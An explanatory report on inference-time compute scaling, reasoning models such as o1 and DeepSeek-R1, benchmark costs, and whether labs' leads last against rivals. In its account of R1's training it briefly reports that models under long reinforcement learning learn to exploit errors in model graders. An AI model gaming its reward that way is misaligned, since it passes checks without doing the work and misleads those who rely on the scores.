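# Inference-time compute scaling and whether it gives frontier AI labs a lasting lead

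## What inference-time compute is, and what would make a lead last

Inference-time compute is the computation a trained AI model uses to produce output, as opposed to the computation used to train it. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, often solve harder problems when they can use more of it on each one, by working longer or making several attempts. Inference scaling means using more compute per task to get better results. The extra compute costs money at every use, and the companies with the most money and chips can use the most of it. Whether this gives them a lead that rivals cannot soon copy is partly a technical question and partly an economic one, since firms have often been first with an invention and earned little from it.

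### How developers build a model, and where the computation goes

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its behaviour depends on its weights, or parameters, a very large set of numbers that the developer adjusts during training. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, and after each prediction the training software changes the weights slightly to make the correct token more likely. Post-training then refines the model, for instance to make it follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. One form of post-training is reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards the model for outputs that score well, which in this report mostly means correct solutions. Deployment begins when the developer offers the finished model to users, through a chat page or as a service that other companies' software can call.

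Inference is running a trained model to produce output. A model's inference budget is the computation it may use on one task, which labs usually count in tokens or dollars. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University, compared pre-training to sending an employee through school and university, and inference to the time the employee then gets to write a report. An employee with ten minutes writes down whatever comes to mind, while one with a hundred or a thousand minutes has time to draft, criticise and rearrange.

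A lab pays to train a model once, but it pays for inference every time someone uses the model. Ord's rough rule in the interview was that a lab that scales inference instead of increasing pre-training tenfold pays about ten times as much for each use. Scaling inference also reduces the number of tasks a lab can serve, because its chips can deliver only so much inference at once. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) considers a hundredfold increase in inference per task, which would let the same chips handle only 1% as many tasks.

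Labs can also use inference compute before releasing a model. A lab might let an existing model work at length on thousands of programming problems, test the answers automatically, and train the next model on the ones that pass. Training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model is called distillation. If it works well, the new model gives answers of similar quality with less compute, so the lab uses the extra compute once, before release, instead of every time someone uses the model. Ord cites reports that OpenAI may have trained o3 on data from many runs of its predecessor, o1.

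### The first reasoning models

The history starts with o1, which OpenAI released in an early version on 12 September 2024. OpenAI presented it as a model that had learned through reinforcement learning to write out intermediate steps, its chain of thought, before answering. Such models are now called reasoning models. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), gives results on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics exam for strong high-school students. The earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average. o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% when the most common answer among 64 attempts counted, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts. Software that manages a model's attempts, tools and memory is called a harness, and it can account for a good part of a score.

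These were OpenAI's own figures on an exam with checkable answers. On a set of abstract puzzles called ARC-AGI, o1 scored only modestly, according to *OpenAI o1 Results* by ARC Prize, which organises the puzzles. The method was still widely adopted by multiple developers, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). OpenAI had expected some copying, and it showed users only a summary of the chain of thought. Its stated reasons included competitive advantage, user experience and keeping the steps available for safety monitoring.

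### Three senses of a lead

A lead in score is the gap between two labs' models on the same test on the same day. A lead in months is the time between the leader first reaching a level of performance and a rival reaching it. A lead in earnings is the extra profit one lab makes over another.

A lab can be well ahead of a rival in score, slightly ahead in time and far behind in earnings. In an invented example, Alder scores 70% on a hard test in January by spending $200 on each problem, while Birch scores 50% by spending $2. In March Birch adopts the same method, raises its budget and also reaches 70%, two months after Alder. By then Alder has reached 85%, so the gap is still 15 points. Few customers want $200 answers, however. Each month, before salaries and research, Alder earns $10,000 by selling 1,000 of them at $210, and Birch earns $1 million by selling a million of its $2 answers at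 $3.

Suppose a year later both labs score 98%, because the test has no harder problems to tell them apart. Neither leads in score, but Birch may keep earning more if its customers have built their own software around its product. A small gap in score can also mean a long lag, if the weaker lab needs a year to gain the last two points on a test.

A lasting lead is an advantage in performance or earnings that remains after rivals have had time to copy what they can. Alder's lead is hard to classify under this definition because Birch copies every result, yet Alder stays two months ahead as long as it keeps improving at the same pace, and its lead shrinks as soon as it stalls. The lead's value depends on how much customers will pay to have something two months early and on what Alder can do with the better model in the meantime.

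### What a rival would have to match

To catch a leader completely, a rival has to match five different things, and some are much easier to obtain than others.

The method is the knowledge of how to train a reasoning model and how to spend a large budget well. It includes published ideas and experience of which training runs fail and why. The leader's success alone shows competitors that the approach is worth the money.

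A rival that knows the method can train its own model, start from an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download and run), distil a model from the leader's answers, or in the worst case steal the weights. Whichever route it takes, it still has to pay to run the model. Ord points out that even a thief who wants to offer the stolen model to many people has to pay for all the inference.

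So a rival must also match the leader's price. A lab that equals the leader's score at ten times the cost per answer will lose most customers to the leader. The useful measure is fixed-capability cost, the price of reaching a set level of performance at a given date. If Alder's 70% score costs $200 per problem in January and $5 in December, buyers who need no more than 70% will then have little reason to care who reached it first.

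A lab's supply of chips limits how many customers it can serve at a given price, and a lab without enough of its own has to rent them, sometimes from a company that also sells a competing model. Customers may also have signed contracts, trained their staff or written software for one lab's product, so a rival with an equally good model has to give them a reason to switch.

### Imitation lag and complementary assets

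Imitation lag is the economists' term for the time a competitor takes to bring out its own version of an innovation. *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* reports data that Edwin Mansfield and his co-workers collected on 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms. On average, copying took about 65% of the innovator's cost and 70% of its time, but for about half of the products it took either less than 40% or more than 100% of the innovator's time. In about one case in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing, often because the innovator had practical know-how that no patent disclosed. Patents gave less protection than people commonly suppose, and competitors imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years.

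Mansfield counted time from the start of the imitator's own research, so the lag that customers see can be much shorter. If a product took 20 months to develop, an average imitator needs 14, and one that starts work six months before the launch releases its version only eight months after it. His products were physical goods, and his cost figures include plant and equipment, whereas a lab that copies a training method needs chips but no factory. His numbers are best treated as a baseline from other industries, and they can't be used directly to estimate how many months an AI lab's lead would last.

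Even a short lead can be valuable. Jovanovic and Wang (2025), in *Idea Diffusion and Property Rights*, note that where patents and similar protections fail, innovators rely on their lead time to recover their investment. Being first can also bring advantages that last after rivals catch up. Montgomery and Lieberman (1988), in their research review *First Movers Advantages*, found three main sources of these advantages: a lead in technology, early control of scarce assets, and the cost to buyers of switching suppliers. But latecomers can use what the pioneer paid to discover, wait until it is clear what works, enter when the technology changes direction, and profit from the pioneer's reluctance to change.

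Marvin Lieberman later became more doubtful about the advantages of pioneers. In his encyclopedia entry *First mover advantage*, he adds network effects to the list, since a product can become more attractive as more people use it. But he also writes that a lead in technology is hard to keep where progress is rapid, and that buying up scarce resources early seldom gives a large advantage in practice. He warns that a pioneer may succeed because of the skills that let it carry out its early entry well, not because it decided to enter early. Similarly, a lab that leads in inference scaling may owe its position more to better researchers than to its early start.

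Complementary assets are the other things a firm needs to earn money from an innovation, such as manufacturing, distribution and after-sales service. The Berkeley economist David Teece made them central to his explanation of why innovators so often lose out. He argued in *Profiting from technological innovation* (1986) that when imitation is easy, the profits may go to whoever owns these assets, leaving the inventor with little. His best-known case, which he retells in a revised version, *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, is the CAT scanner. The British company EMI developed it and introduced it into the United States in 1973. Within six years EMI had lost its market lead, and by the eighth year it had left the business, while later entrants went on making money from scanners.

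Teece distinguishes general-purpose assets, which any firm can buy or hire, from specialised ones that only work with a particular innovation. A chip that runs one lab's model can usually run another's. On his account, such an asset protects nobody while it is freely available, so owning many chips would secure a lead only if rivals could not get enough of them. Customers' habits and a lab's own products are more specialised. Teece (2018), in *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy*, applied the argument to AI, writing that firms using freely available machine-learning software need complements of their own, such as large amounts of high-quality data and a distinct product.

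### Two opposed expectations

Many of these considerations suggest that inference scaling will help smaller firms to compete. Rivals can learn the method, and the Chinese company DeepSeek matched o1 within months with its open-weight model R1. A firm can also start small, since it pays for inference as it goes. Ord observes that selling a language model used to resemble selling software, with a very large initial outlay and a low cost for each extra customer, which tends to leave a handful of large suppliers. He suggests that smaller companies may find room if more of the spending moves to the moment of use. Developers can also choose where to spend. They can give a difficult proof 1,000 times the usual budget and spend nothing extra on easy questions, whereas a larger pre-training run makes every query more expensive. Inference is also easier than training to spread over several sites, so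 the work doesn't have to happen in one giant data centre.

The same running costs could instead help a lead last. If a model performs at its best only with a large inference budget, access to chips matters more than having the model, as Ord also argues. An open-weight model that needs enormous amounts of inference is less useful to those who download it than one that gives equally good answers with little compute. Owners of large fleets of chips can offer the high-budget version to many customers, while a smaller lab has to ration it or charge more. In the first version of his essay *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), Ord wrote that rapid scaling of inference in deployment would lower the importance of open-weight models. Eight months later he had softened this to "somewhat lower".

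Both expectations can be right about different kinds of lead. A small firm may match the leader's score on a hundred hard problems but be unable to serve a million customers at that standard, so the lag is short but the difference in earnings is large. The expectations do conflict over chips. If supply is short, the owner of the largest fleet decides who gets to compete, but it loses most of that advantage if anyone can rent enough chips at a fair price. Using inference during training complicates both cases. It can produce a model that needs only modest compute when customers use it, which weakens the argument from running costs. Having more chips would then help earlier, during training, where competitors cannot observe the advantage.

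## How extra compute improves answers, and where the gains stop

A lab can spend extra inference compute on one question in four main ways. The model can reason for longer before it answers. It can answer many times, and software then picks one of the answers. It can develop several partial solutions in parallel while software drops the weak ones. Or it can work as an agent, using tools such as a code interpreter and seeing the results before it chooses its next step. How much each method helps depends heavily on whether the model, the software or real-world feedback can distinguish good answers from bad ones.

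### One long chain of thought

The simplest technique is to let the model write a longer chain of thought. Software can force it to continue by blocking the token that ends the output or by inserting an instruction to check the work. All the extra compute goes into one line of reasoning, so there is no need to choose between answers at the end. But if the model misreads the question early on, it has to correct the mistake within the same chain, because no other attempt began from a different reading.

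The model must also have learned to use the extra length. Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* attributes most of the improvement in the first reasoning models to longer chains of thought, about 30 times longer in his example. RL made the models somewhat better at the same length, but its larger effect was to make the extra length useful. Even then, some chains don't finish. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b on competition mathematics and found that 16% of its responses hit the limit of 81,920 tokens at high reasoning effort, compared with none at low effort.

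### Many attempts, with a vote or a checker

A lab can also have the model answer the same question many times. The attempts differ because the software picks each token partly at random, and they can run at once on different chips, so the user needn't wait longer. The hard part is choosing which answer to return. The software can return the most common one, which works if the answers are easy to compare, like numbers, and if the model's wrong answers differ from one another. If most attempts contain the same mistake, the software will return that mistake however many attempts the lab runs.

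Alternatively, another model can score the attempts. Its errors matter more as the number of attempts grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong answer that scores very well. Exact checks, such as running a program against tests or verifying a formal proof by computer, work best. But incomplete tests will also let through more bad programs as the number of attempts grows.

### Search over partial solutions

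In a search, the software scores unfinished solutions and uses the remaining compute on the better ones. For a long proof, the model might write ten possible first steps, keep the best two and write ten continuations of each. This can take less compute than completing ten proofs, most of which go wrong at the start.

Choosing which partial solutions to continue requires judging unfinished work, which is usually harder than judging a final answer. Developers can train a scoring model on individual steps labelled right or wrong. They can also complete a partial solution several times and count how many completions succeed, but this uses more compute and still requires a check on the final answers. Hariri and colleagues point out that dropping partial solutions carries a risk that plain repetition doesn't. Once the software has dropped every one that leads to the correct answer, no amount of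 further compute can recover it. Dropping a partial solution is safe only when a check proves that no continuation can succeed, as when a half-filled sudoku already has two sevens in the same row. Learned scores generally don't provide that proof, so software that relies on them can drop a solution that would have succeeded.

### Long agent runs with tools

A coding agent edits a program, runs the tests, reads the error messages and edits again, sometimes for hours. The test results give it information it could not have worked out by reasoning alone, and it finds many mistakes early enough to correct them. The record of such a run soon exceeds the amount of text a model can read at once, so the harness (the software that runs the agent) replaces the older parts with a summary. An agent therefore needs a harness that keeps the useful parts and an environment that gives useful feedback. Software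 provides that feedback, but medical advice mostly doesn't, because the patient's outcome comes much later.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Repeated attempts are the easiest technique to quantify. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, and a perfect checker recognises any correct answer, the chance of success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 1%, one attempt nearly always fails, but 100 attempts succeed 63% of the time and 300 succeed 95% of the time. Without the checker, the same 100 attempts are almost useless because they contain only one correct answer on average, and a vote would very rarely choose it.

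Success on a whole test rises much more slowly. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves, which researchers call the pass rate at k, and found that a simple formula fits it well:

log(pass rate at k attempts) ≈ a·k^b, with a and b both negative.

The parameter a sets the pass rate for a single attempt, and b sets how quickly more attempts improve it. With the invented values a = −2 and b = −0.3, the pass rate is 14% at one attempt, 37% at ten, 61% at a hundred and 78% at a thousand. In this example, making ten times as many attempts roughly halves the logarithm of the pass rate, so beyond a hundred attempts, each further tenfold increase adds fewer percentage points than the one before.

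This seems to conflict with the earlier calculation, in which the chance of failing a single problem shrinks exponentially. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) attribute the slower curve to how success rates are distributed across the problems in a test. In an invented test of 100 problems, suppose the model has a 50% chance per attempt on 40 problems, a 1% chance on 30, a 0.01% chance on 20 and no chance on the last 10. One attempt at each problem solves about 20 of them, ten attempts solve about 43, a hundred solve 59, a thousand solve 72 and ten thousand solve 83. Progress slows because the easy problems are solved first and the remaining solvable ones need many more attempts.

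The invented test also has a ceiling of 90 problems, whereas the fitted formula approaches 100% as k grows. Real curves flatten for this reason and for others. The model may keep making the same error, so that its attempts aren't usefully independent, or it may lack a fact that reasoning can't supply. The software may also fail to choose the correct answer even when one of the attempts is correct.

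### Finding a correct answer and choosing it

Hariri and colleagues measured that last problem directly. They released 1,403,520 attempts by open-weight reasoning models so that other researchers can test selection rules without generating the answers again. In one part of the collection, 20 model configurations each made 80 attempts at 120 competition mathematics problems. For the median configuration, a single attempt was correct 56% of the time. At least one of the 80 attempts was correct on 82% of the problems, and all 80 were correct on only 15%.

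How much extra attempts help depends on the rule for selecting an answer. The configuration with the best single-attempt score, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3, was right 76% of the time with one attempt. Its pool of 80 attempts contained a correct answer for 92% of the problems, but voting chose correctly for only 78%, so 80 times the compute raised accuracy by less than 3 of the 16 available percentage points. When the researchers instead picked the attempt whose tokens the model had given the highest average probability, accuracy fell to 66%, worse than a single attempt.

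On 186 newer competition problems, another model scored each answer without seeing the solution. Depending on which model wrote the answers and its effort setting, the software still returned a wrong answer on 8% to 16% of the problems even though the pool contained a correct one. Many short attempts can also be a poor substitute for longer reasoning. On the same problems, eighty attempts by gpt-oss-20b at low effort contained a correct answer for 73% of them, compared with 94% at high effort.

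The largest part of the collection covers 3,600 graduate-level questions. With high effort, gpt-oss-20b answered 45% correctly on an average attempt, and at least one of its 80 attempts was correct for 82%. These questions are multiple choice, so lucky guesses inflate the second figure. Even so, all 80 attempts failed on 650 of them.

### What larger budgets buy on current tests

Most of those models are small by the standards of the leading labs. The broadest measurements of frontier models come from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. On five of these they tested six models, three each from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026. They made ten runs per task, with budgets of 5 to 30 million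 tokens. The model could submit an answer, think again and submit another. In half of the runs, the software reported whether each answer was right, or gave a score where the test allows partial credit. In the other half, it confirmed only that the answer had been saved.

The table compares scores from McFadyen and colleagues, averaged over models, at their largest budget and at the budget evaluators commonly use. The last column gives the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

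| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1 |
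| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

The gain on Terminal-Bench looks small mainly because its usual token budget is already large. Per tenfold increase in tokens, the gain is close to that on FrontierMath, although this estimate is rough because it comes from only a 37% increase. All six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at the token limit. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench rise much less with extra tokens, and on HealthBench every model had levelled off within the usual 16,000. The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems, some of which may have been in newer models' training data.

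Cybersecurity scores kept rising for longer. The institute had run ten models on 71 exercises in which the model breaks into a system to find a hidden string of text, with up to 50 million tokens per run. All ten were still improving at the limit. Five models also attempted a simulated 32-step attack with up to 100 million tokens, and three were still improving. The other two levelled off, the oldest (Claude Sonnet 4.5) at a low score and the newest (Claude Mythos Preview) at a high one.

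Telling the model whether its answer was right made a large difference on some tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting raised the model's first-answer score by 25 points with this feedback and by 9 points without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16 and 13 points. Even the scores without feedback are generous, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as a success if any of its submissions was correct. When they counted only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks, and on HealthBench models often reached a good answer and then abandoned it.

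They also compared spending a fixed budget on one long run with splitting it into ten runs of a tenth the length, again counting a success if any run succeeded. Ten short runs did far better on the two tests that involve no tools, raising the score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%. On the software and mathematics tests, the gain was 3 to 6 points and appeared only when the budget was close to the maximum. For GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, splitting the budget lowered the score on FrontierMath. Newer models were generally better at using one long run.

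Newer models solved harder tasks and solved them more consistently, but their savings in tokens per solved task were uneven. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off at smaller token budgets than their successors. Extra tokens may therefore stop helping a lab with an older model at a budget where they still help the leader. These results come from one simple harness, and a better one might change where the models level off.

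### Open mathematics at $300 a problem

Some of the hardest questions also have a near-perfect checker. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, introduces a benchmark of 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester who maintains the list of Erdős problems, chose them from 652 open problems for their difficulty and interest. The model must write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, so that a computer can check every step and identify correct attempts without guesswork.

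A checker this strict makes each success take more work. An OpenAI model settled a famous Erdős problem about distances between points in the plane with an 18-page proof. A later version in Lean took 1.2 million lines of code, mostly because it had to derive an established result that the Lean library lacked. Adamczewski and Bloom warn in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the scores may therefore understate the models' mathematical ability. Their agent could delegate work to helper agents and read 476,000 mathematics papers offline, although neither feature had improved accuracy over a basic agent on a similar benchmark.

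Each model got one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, at a cost of $218 and $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts with larger, though not unlimited, budgets and with variations in the agent's setup. Counting every attempt, Astra solved five problems at a total cost of more than $220,000, compared with two for about $20,000 in the official run. Its 14 successful attempts cost at most $5,400 in total. It solved two of the problems on every attempt, for $47 to $271 each time, and the other three on some attempts, for $363 to $1,384. Another 172 attempts at the remaining problems all failed. Astra could either solve a problem for a modest sum or not solve it at the budgets Epoch AI tried, much like the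 mixed test in the invented example.

Others have since solved many more. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, listed 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October 2026, many of them through OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. It's unclear whether a better model or a larger budget made the difference. Adamczewski and Bloom had complained that companies' earlier announcements of this kind often left out the number of attempts and the compute used.

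### Whether a weaker model can buy its way level

A rival with a weaker model can sometimes match the leader by spending more on each answer. Brown and colleagues found that many attempts by a weaker model could beat a single attempt by a stronger one, sometimes at a competitive cost. They counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct, so the result applies only to work with a reliable checker. The leader can also make many attempts with its stronger model.

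*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) estimates how much inference compute can substitute for training compute. The post came out of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international limit on training compute and so has reason to ask whether inference could get around one. Ruiloba Portilla grouped public test results by the models' estimated training compute and the tokens they used, then averaged the top ten scores in each group. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10^24 operations needed 1.6 million tokens for the test, while models trained with about 10^25 operations needed 111,300.

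According to the post, a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much inference compute to match the original, or 1.4 orders of magnitude. The post's token counts give a ratio of only 14, or about 1.2 orders. Both figures fall within the range of one to two orders that Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson proposed in an earlier analysis. Ord uses older estimates that a thousandfold increase in inference matches a hundredfold increase in training, or 1.5 orders of inference for each factor of ten in training. If Birch, the weaker lab in the earlier example, had used a tenth of Alder's training compute, it would need roughly 14 to 30 times as many tokens per answer to match Alder.

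It is hard to tell from these numbers how much extra compute is needed. The models that used more training compute also differ in age, training data and post-training, and for most closed models the training compute is an outside estimate. Tokens are an imperfect measure too, because a smaller model usually does less computation per token, so 14 times the tokens may take less than 14 times the compute. Ruiloba Portilla also found that scores stop rising beyond some number of tokens, after which a weaker model can't catch up by using more.

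OpenAI's gpt-oss models allow a cleaner comparison, since the company released the 20b and 120b versions on the same day. The larger model took about nine times as much training compute and scored higher at every inference budget. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, it also gained about five times as much per additional token as the smaller model. On tau2-bench, a test of customer-service conversations, the smaller model gained more per token. Ruiloba Portilla suggests that harder tasks favour the larger model. The evidence is limited because each estimate of gain per token comes from only two points, the low and high effort settings.

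In its runs on Erdős problems, Epoch AI gave the larger budgets only to Astra, so the runs don't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol would have solved a problem with a $3,000 budget.

### The o1 charts and the returns to reinforcement learning

Leading labs also differ in how much RL they use in training. The only public evidence of how much this helps comes from a few charts. When OpenAI announced o1, it published two graphs of the model's score on the AIME mathematics exam, one against RL compute and one against inference compute. The horizontal axes had no numbers, but Ord reads each as covering a factor of about 100. Over that range, more inference raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%, and more RL raised it from about 33% to 66%. The RL line is about half as steep on a logarithmic scale, so the same gain takes twice as many factors of ten. Ord concludes that matching 100 times more inference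 takes about 10,000 times more RL.

He checks this against a later OpenAI chart, on which the score rose from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grew 10,000-fold between early o1 and the finished o3. In other OpenAI charts, o3, with ten times o1's RL compute, did about as well as o1 would with three times as many tokens. The 10,000 is a round number. Taken literally, his chart readings imply about 4,000 for o1 and about 7,000 for o3, both far more than 100.

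Scaling up RL was cheap at first because labs started from so little of it. In Ord's illustration, the tenfold increase in RL from o1 to o3 raised the total training cost from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pre-training. To get the same improvement from inference, OpenAI would have had to pay for three times as many tokens every time someone used the model. Once a lab spends as much on RL as on pre-training, however, the next tenfold increase in RL multiplies its total training cost by 5.5. An xAI chart from July 2025 suggested that Grok 4 had already reached that point. Ord wrote in October 2025 that the other leading labs were probably close to it and that cheap gains from RL would end after perhaps one more tenfold increase.

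Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) disputes both the measurement and the forecast. The charts have unlabelled axes and few points, and outsiders don't know the details that often change such slopes. Better RL algorithms can also make the line steeper. In one comparison that Epoch AI cites, a newer algorithm had more than twice the slope of an older one, though the comparison used far less compute than OpenAI did. OpenAI also had little reason to make its early RL efficient while that training cost so little. Epoch AI adds that the price of reaching a given score falls quickly, so high inference costs may not last.

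Epoch AI agrees with Ord that when a model can already solve a task with enough inference, adding inference is often cheaper than adding RL. It suggests that Ord understates the returns to inference, because he mostly leaves out techniques like repeated attempts. But it points out that RL also lets models do tasks that they couldn't do before with any amount of inference, and Ord's exchange rate has no meaning for these tasks. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solve harder tasks, but labs rarely publish how much RL went into a model, so this finding can't settle the argument.

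The disagreement affects how far behind a rival would be. On Ord's figures, a lab with a tenth of the leader's RL compute can reach the same score by using about three times as many tokens per answer, so it has higher costs but little other disadvantage. If Epoch AI is right that algorithms and training tasks matter more, two labs with equal budgets could get different results from RL, and the weaker one would have to learn how the other trains its models.

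## How quickly rivals copied the method

When OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024, it explained the general idea but withheld the training details, including the questions, the rules for rewarding answers and the size of the training run. Competitors had to work out the rest themselves, so the next few months are a well-dated example of how long a weaker lab needs to learn what the leader knows.

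### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

Alibaba's Qwen team released an open-weight reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, in November 2024 without disclosing its training method. Google followed in December with Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking Experimental. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1 with open weights and a paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), that described its training in detail.

R1 came out 130 days after OpenAI announced o1. DeepSeek compared it with a later version of o1, dated 17 December 2024, 34 days before R1's release. R1 solved 79.8% of the AIME mathematics problems against 79.2% for o1, and the two had similar ratings in competitive programming. o1 scored higher on graduate-level science questions (75.7% to 71.5%), a code-editing test (61.7% to 53.3%) and short factual questions (47.0% to 30.1%). DeepSeek took o1's figures from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble accessing the model from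 mainland China, so the testing conditions may have differed.

DeepSeek also had a head start, because its researchers had published the reinforcement learning algorithm behind R1 in February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared. It had therefore worked on the method for longer than the gap between the two releases, as had the imitators of the industrial products Mansfield studied.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

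DeepSeek began with V3-Base, a large model that it had pre-trained but not yet taught to follow instructions. In its first experiment, R1-Zero, it applied RL directly, without worked examples from people. The model answered questions with checkable answers in mathematics, programming, science and logic. It earned one reward for a correct answer and another for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. Software compared mathematical answers with known solutions and ran programs against tests. DeepSeek did not use another model to grade the reasoning, because it had found that a model in long RL training learns to exploit the grader's mistakes.

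The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares the model's attempts at a question with one another. The model answers each question 16 times. If r_i is the reward for attempt i, GRPO gives that attempt the score

A_i = (r_i − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards).

Suppose four of the 16 answers are right. Each right answer earns 1 and each wrong one 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Measured in standard deviations from the mean, each right answer scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The training software then makes the tokens in high-scoring answers more likely and those in low-scoring answers less likely. It also caps the effect of any single answer and uses a penalty to keep the model close to a recent version of itself. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from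 the question, so the developer needs questions that the model gets right only some of the time.

PPO, an older algorithm, takes more memory and computation than GRPO because it trains a second model of about the same size to predict the rewards. When DeepSeek compared the two on a smaller model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at PPO's usual settings, but nearly as well after careful tuning.

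R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. DeepSeek limited each attempt to 32,768 tokens and doubled that limit late in the run. The model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% with a vote over 16 attempts. Its answers also grew longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent, although DeepSeek had not given it examples of such reasoning. This step therefore did not require the o1 chains of thought that OpenAI had hidden from rivals. However, DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages in V3-Base's training data contained many answers from OpenAI models, and critics claim that R1 drew on American models more directly.

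R1-Zero was a poor product, because its reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages. DeepSeek built R1 in four further stages:

1. It collected correct, readable solutions from R1-Zero, rewrote them in a conversational style with the help of human annotators and its V3 model, and fine-tuned V3-Base on thousands of them. (Fine-tuning is further training on example answers.) The AIME score of the resulting model was only 59.0%.
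2. It applied RL again, with an extra reward for reasoning in a consistent language. The score recovered to 74.0%.
3. It had this model write several answers to each of many questions and kept the correct ones, which gave about 600,000 reasoning examples. It added about 200,000 examples of tasks such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned on the whole set. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) points out that this stage started afresh from V3-Base and did not continue from the previous model. The score was 78.1%.
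4. It ran a second round of RL that combined checkable questions with general requests, for which other models graded helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek used those graders only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use led the model to exploit them. The finished R1 scored 79.8%.

The finished model scored only about two points higher than R1-Zero on this exam. The later stages mostly made the model more pleasant to use and better at general requests. DeepSeek also fine-tuned six smaller open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on the same 800,000 examples. The smallest had 1.5 billion parameters.

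DeepSeek put the cost of R1's reasoning stages at $294,000, made up of $202,000 for R1-Zero, $82,000 for R1 and $10,000 for the fine-tuning data. This figure is based on 147,000 hours on Nvidia H800 chips at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It excludes trial runs on a smaller model, salaries and, most importantly, the base model, V3. DeepSeek had earlier put the cost of training V3 at about $5.6 million on the same rental basis, so the reasoning stages added only about 5%. A competitor without a comparable base model had to pay for one too, at least until it could download DeepSeek's.

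### The cheap replications of early 2025

University groups soon reported much lower costs. A Berkeley group trained Sky-T1 on outputs from QwQ and said the training cost under $450. In the best-known example, *s1* (2025), researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight Alibaba model, on only 1,000 examples, with reasoning and answers taken from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours, which would cost about $14 at DeepSeek's price of $2 per chip-hour.

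The table sets the result beside the scores that DeepSeek published for R1 and o1.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (s1's starting point) | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| s1-32B | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| o1 (version of 17 December 2024) | 79.2% | 96.4% | 75.7% |

The s1 researchers also forced their model to keep reasoning after it would have stopped. Its AIME score rose with the extra length, but *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which presents the same experiments, reports that the gains ended at about six extensions. Further extensions sent the model into repetitive loops. The original Qwen model did not match s1 even by voting over as many as 64 attempts, so the short training had improved the model in a way that repeated attempts alone did not.

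The $14 covered only the last step in building s1. Alibaba had paid to pre-train the base model, and Google had paid to develop the teacher. The project trained s1 to imitate reasoning that the teacher had already learned, so it did not reproduce the RL that produces such reasoning. s1 also scored 23 points below R1 on the AIME. The low price shows that a model with good pre-training needs few examples to start using longer chains of thought, but not that a newcomer could have built o1, or even R1, for that money.

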